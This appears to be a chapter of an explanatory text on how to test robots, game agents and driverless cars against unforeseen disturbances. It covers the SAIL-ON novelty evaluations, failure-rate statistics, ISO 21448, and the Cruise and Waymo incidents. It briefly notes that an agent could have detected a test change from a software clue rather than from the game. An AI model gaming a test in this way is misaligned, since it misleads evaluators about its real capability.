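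### Tests that the developers cannot see

A team that holds out some disturbances from training to use as a test still knows what they are. DARPA criticised research in which the same people develop the solution and create the novelty in its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*. It defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions.

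The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, report that six teams built the tests and ten built the agents, with a "firewall" between the two groups. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one, so a design that suited a single game was not enough. The table gives their chess examples and adds an equivalent for a walking robot:

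| Type of novelty | Chess | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | The floor is made of loose tubes |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A dog starts to chase the robot |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | People step over the robot instead of around it |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | The charger is now at the top of a step |
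| Interactions | A capture removes both pieces | The ground gives way under each foot |
| Environment | All pieces move forward every three turns | The floor sways like a ship's deck |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | A person who used to help now blocks the way |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Sprinklers come on and soak the floor |

Most of the domains were games, where evaluators can change the rules easily and safely. SAIL-ON is therefore more useful as a model for testing than as evidence about robots.

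*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the tests for Monopoly. An agent might play 40 games in a row, with a change that starts at game 10 and lasts until the end. Its developers don't know what the change is or when it will begin. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and repeated the series many times, because dice make single results unreliable.

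Even a small change can matter. On the American Monopoly board, a player must own both dark blue properties before building on either. If one of them, Boardwalk, turns lime green, it becomes a colour group of its own and its owner can build there immediately. An agent that understood the rules would take advantage of this.

SAIL-ON measured detection separately from performance. A detection counted only if the tested agent had raised no alarm before the change. For performance, the evaluators divided the tested agent's score after the change by a non-adaptive agent's score before it. If the non-adaptive agent wins 60% of games before the change and the tested agent wins 45% after it, the ratio is 0.75. A second measure was the tested agent's share of the two agents' combined score after the change. If the non-adaptive agent now wins only 20%, that share is 45/(45 + 20), or 69%. The evaluators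 also calculated scores for the first and last tenth of the games after the change to show whether the tested agent was learning.

An agent that was better at Monopoly from the start could get the same scores on these ratios without adapting at all, so readers also need its results from before the change.

The tests were not completely blind. DARPA asked the evaluators and developers to maintain the list of novelty types together, so the developers knew the categories but not the particular changes. The evaluators also released some novelties between evaluations to help the developers improve. Kejriwal and Thomas add that the tests relied on good faith, because an agent could have detected a change from a clue in the software instead of from the game.

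### What the hidden tests found

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Monopoly. The agent estimates the value of each possible move from the current rents, cash and dice probabilities, and updates these quantities when they change. In an independent evaluation, it won 76% of unchanged games against three baseline players, compared with an even share of 25%.

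| What changed | Detected (easy / medium / hard) | Games won afterwards (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of objects or actions | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Attributes, such as rents | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| Positions and colour groups | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

The agent did best on most measures and coped well with most changes, but the hidden tests revealed a weakness on hard new classes. It won little more than an even share of those games, and a competing agent won 43% of them.

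The agent did best on changes to attributes, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had anticipated some changes of that sort. They did not know the test set, but they had programmed the agent to check for extra dice, extra sides and biased rolls. Good engineers can guess part of a hidden test, so a high score may reflect good guesses about the test. That is acceptable if the guesses also help in the real world.

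With hard changes to positions and colours, the agent noticed the change in only a third of trials but still won 82% of games. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded, for the whole programme, that good performance after a change does not directly depend on detecting it. They also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. In Monopoly, for example, the agent won more games after "hard" layout changes than after "easy" ones.

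Human players can help check that a test is fair. *NovPhy* (2023) uses SAIL-ON's hierarchy to create unfamiliar physics puzzles in Science Birds. Holder and colleagues report that people outperformed the AI agents tested on these puzzles, so the agents' failures can't be explained by unsolvable puzzles.

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it hard for reviewers to verify results, because they cannot see the novelties. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing each set of novelties after its last use, although they could not then reuse that set for blind tests.

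### No failures in 1,000 trials

However the testers choose the disturbances, they need enough trials. If a controller's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three because the bound is about three divided by the number of trials. One failure in those 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

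Even 0.3% may be too high. If each trial lasts 15 seconds, it allows a failure every 83 minutes of operation.

The bound applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose all 1,000 took place on dry ground, the robot always falls on ice, and ice makes up 1% of its working conditions. Its failure rate in service is then at least 1%, more than three times the bound. The calculation is correct, but the trials were not a random sample of the robot's working conditions. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly have included ice, since the chance of missing it is about one in 23,000.

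The bound is also weaker when trial outcomes share a cause. Suppose the team ran 100 trials at each of ten sites, and the ground at a site determines whether the robot passes every trial there or fails every one. The team then has only ten independent results, and the bound is 26%.

The same reasoning applies to kinds of disturbance. Suppose eight copies of a controller are each trained without a different kind of disturbance, and each passes when tested on the kind left out of its training. The failure rate on further kinds could still be as high as 31%, however many trials each copy completed. An agent that mastered all 50 novelties in a hidden library could still fail on nearly 6% of others. Both figures also assume that the tested kinds are a random sample of everything that might happen, which no team can arrange because somebody had to think of each kind tested.

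### How often will something new turn up?

A log of past disturbances can indicate how often new kinds will appear. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of them are of kinds that occurred only once, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

Suppose a fleet of robots has logged 500 disturbances, including 15 of kinds that appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is 15/500, or 3%.

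This works because an event removed from the log at random can stand in for the next one. It is new to the other 499 only if none of them is of the same kind, which is true of 15 of the 500 events. Because the estimate depends on so few events, it could easily be off by a percentage point. The chance of a new kind falls as robots encounter new kinds and add them to the log, so we should expect slightly fewer than three new kinds in the next 100 events.

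The estimate depends on how engineers label events. If they use only four labels (forces, changed dynamics, sensor errors and delays), probably none will occur just once, and the estimate will be zero. If they record every gust to a thousandth of a metre per second, almost every event will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. Useful labels separate events that require different responses from the controller.

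The method assumes that events are independent and that the conditions producing them stay the same. A log from an Arizona summer does not give the chance of a new disturbance during a Boston winter. Shared causes can make the estimate even less accurate. Suppose the 500 events came from 50 storms, each of which caused ten events of a single kind never logged before. No kind occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero, although every storm brought one. Counting each storm as one event would raise the estimate to 50 out of 50.

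A kind of disturbance that is new to the log may be harmless. It is also not necessarily an unknown unknown, because the team may have simulated it. Engineers can therefore compare each logged event with the family of simulated disturbances and record the share that falls outside it. The log will omit disturbances that nobody noticed or that destroyed the recorder, so any figure calculated from it will omit them too.

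### From the simulator to the road

Developers can also test a system on real hardware and in real surroundings, which they do not fully control. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, injected faults and confirmed that monitors could detect them. The requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig then exposed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

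*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which planning software for an underwater vehicle treated any change in its readings as a change in the world. This was true in the simulator, but at sea, sensor noise can make such software replan endlessly, so the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. Its developers had to group similar readings before the software could work in open water. One trial at sea would probably have revealed more about this problem than many additional simulated missions.

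ISO 21448, the safety standard for automated driving, combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards. It covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, for example because the specification left out a necessary behaviour or a pedestrian detector is not good enough. The current edition is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

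Under the standard, developers should reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. They can look for these scenarios with long road tests, randomly varied simulations and analysis of unusual combinations of conditions. When testing exposes one, they can change the car or restrict where it drives. They must also state how much risk is acceptable, set a testing target that would support a claim that the car meets that limit, and argue that the remaining risk is low enough for release. After release, the standard requires a process for monitoring the cars in use and resolving new problems.

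The standard does not set a single acceptable risk for every vehicle. Suppose a company decides that its cars should cause fewer than one hazardous event per million hours. By the rule of three, it needs about three million hours without such an event. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total. If the software changes during that time, the company also has to justify counting the hours driven before the change.

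This evidence is much better than a few demonstrations, but it cannot rule out unknown hazards. Three million hours in one city may not include an earthquake, and a hazard that affects the whole fleet at once cannot be counted as a thousand independent trials.

### Two failures in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It told the US road-safety regulator in its recall report that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

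Cruise had foreseen that its cars might crash and that a stopped car could be a hazard to traffic. It had apparently not prepared the cars for a case in which the software misjudged the crash and pulling over would injure someone. People outside the team, such as ambulance crews, would have recognised the danger of moving a car with a person underneath.

A simulation with a person under the car could have revealed the problem. Engineers could also have run a more general test without imagining that accident, by giving the software a wrong description of each crash and checking whether its next action was still safe. This test seems obvious only in hindsight, because before the accident engineers would have had many possible combinations of sensor errors and emergency responses to test.

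On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and some driverless Waymo taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

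The procedure had worked during smaller outages, but Waymo had not adequately prepared for the number of requests a large fleet would make in a citywide power cut. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute, 200 will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one will take five minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at 7,000 dark signals would not reveal this problem, because it occurs only when many cars need help from the same staff at once.

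Self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure what to do (Fortune, 2025). This may be safe for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. A gradual release would not have exposed the problem while the fleet was small. A load test could have, by simulating requests from every car at once, whatever the reason for them.

Waymo's remedies include giving its cars more information about regional outages and revising its emergency procedures. The information should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could produce a surge of requests for different reasons. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by LexisNexis, argued that regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. The most useful proof would cover the effects that many emergencies share, such as blocked roads, lost communications and overloaded staff, which testers can reproduce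 without predicting every cause.

Some failures in service involve known hazards rather than unknown unknowns. Commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, mentions that Waymo's cars had failed to stop for school buses. Any reasonable list of road hazards includes school buses, so better testing of known hazards would have helped.

### Questions for any claim of tolerance

A claim that a system tolerates unknown unknowns is only as good as the answers to these questions:

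1. Who chose the test disturbances? The strongest answer is an outside team that chose them after the developers had finished the controller, and that reported every result.
2. What did training include? Without a list of disturbances and their ranges, readers cannot tell whether the test went beyond them.
3. Was the disturbance a new kind or a larger version of a familiar one? A load of 7 kilograms after training with 6 is a test of range.
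4. Did it require a new response, as reversed wiring does, or only a stronger or gentler version of a familiar one?
5. What was the comparison? To credit a training method, the team needs an otherwise identical controller that trained without it.
6. How many independent sites, faults and kinds of disturbance did the tests cover? Thousands of runs at one site are still evidence about one site.
7. What counted as success? A robot that stands still may never fall, so the results should include unfinished tasks, delays and false alarms.
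8. Did the disturbance also affect the backup? Tests should include failures of shared sensors and computers, and a surge in demand for human help.
9. What has changed since the test? New software, a new city or a larger fleet can make old results irrelevant.
10. What happens when the system meets something new in service? The operator should be able to detect it, limit the harm, and add it to the tests before the rest of the fleet meets it.
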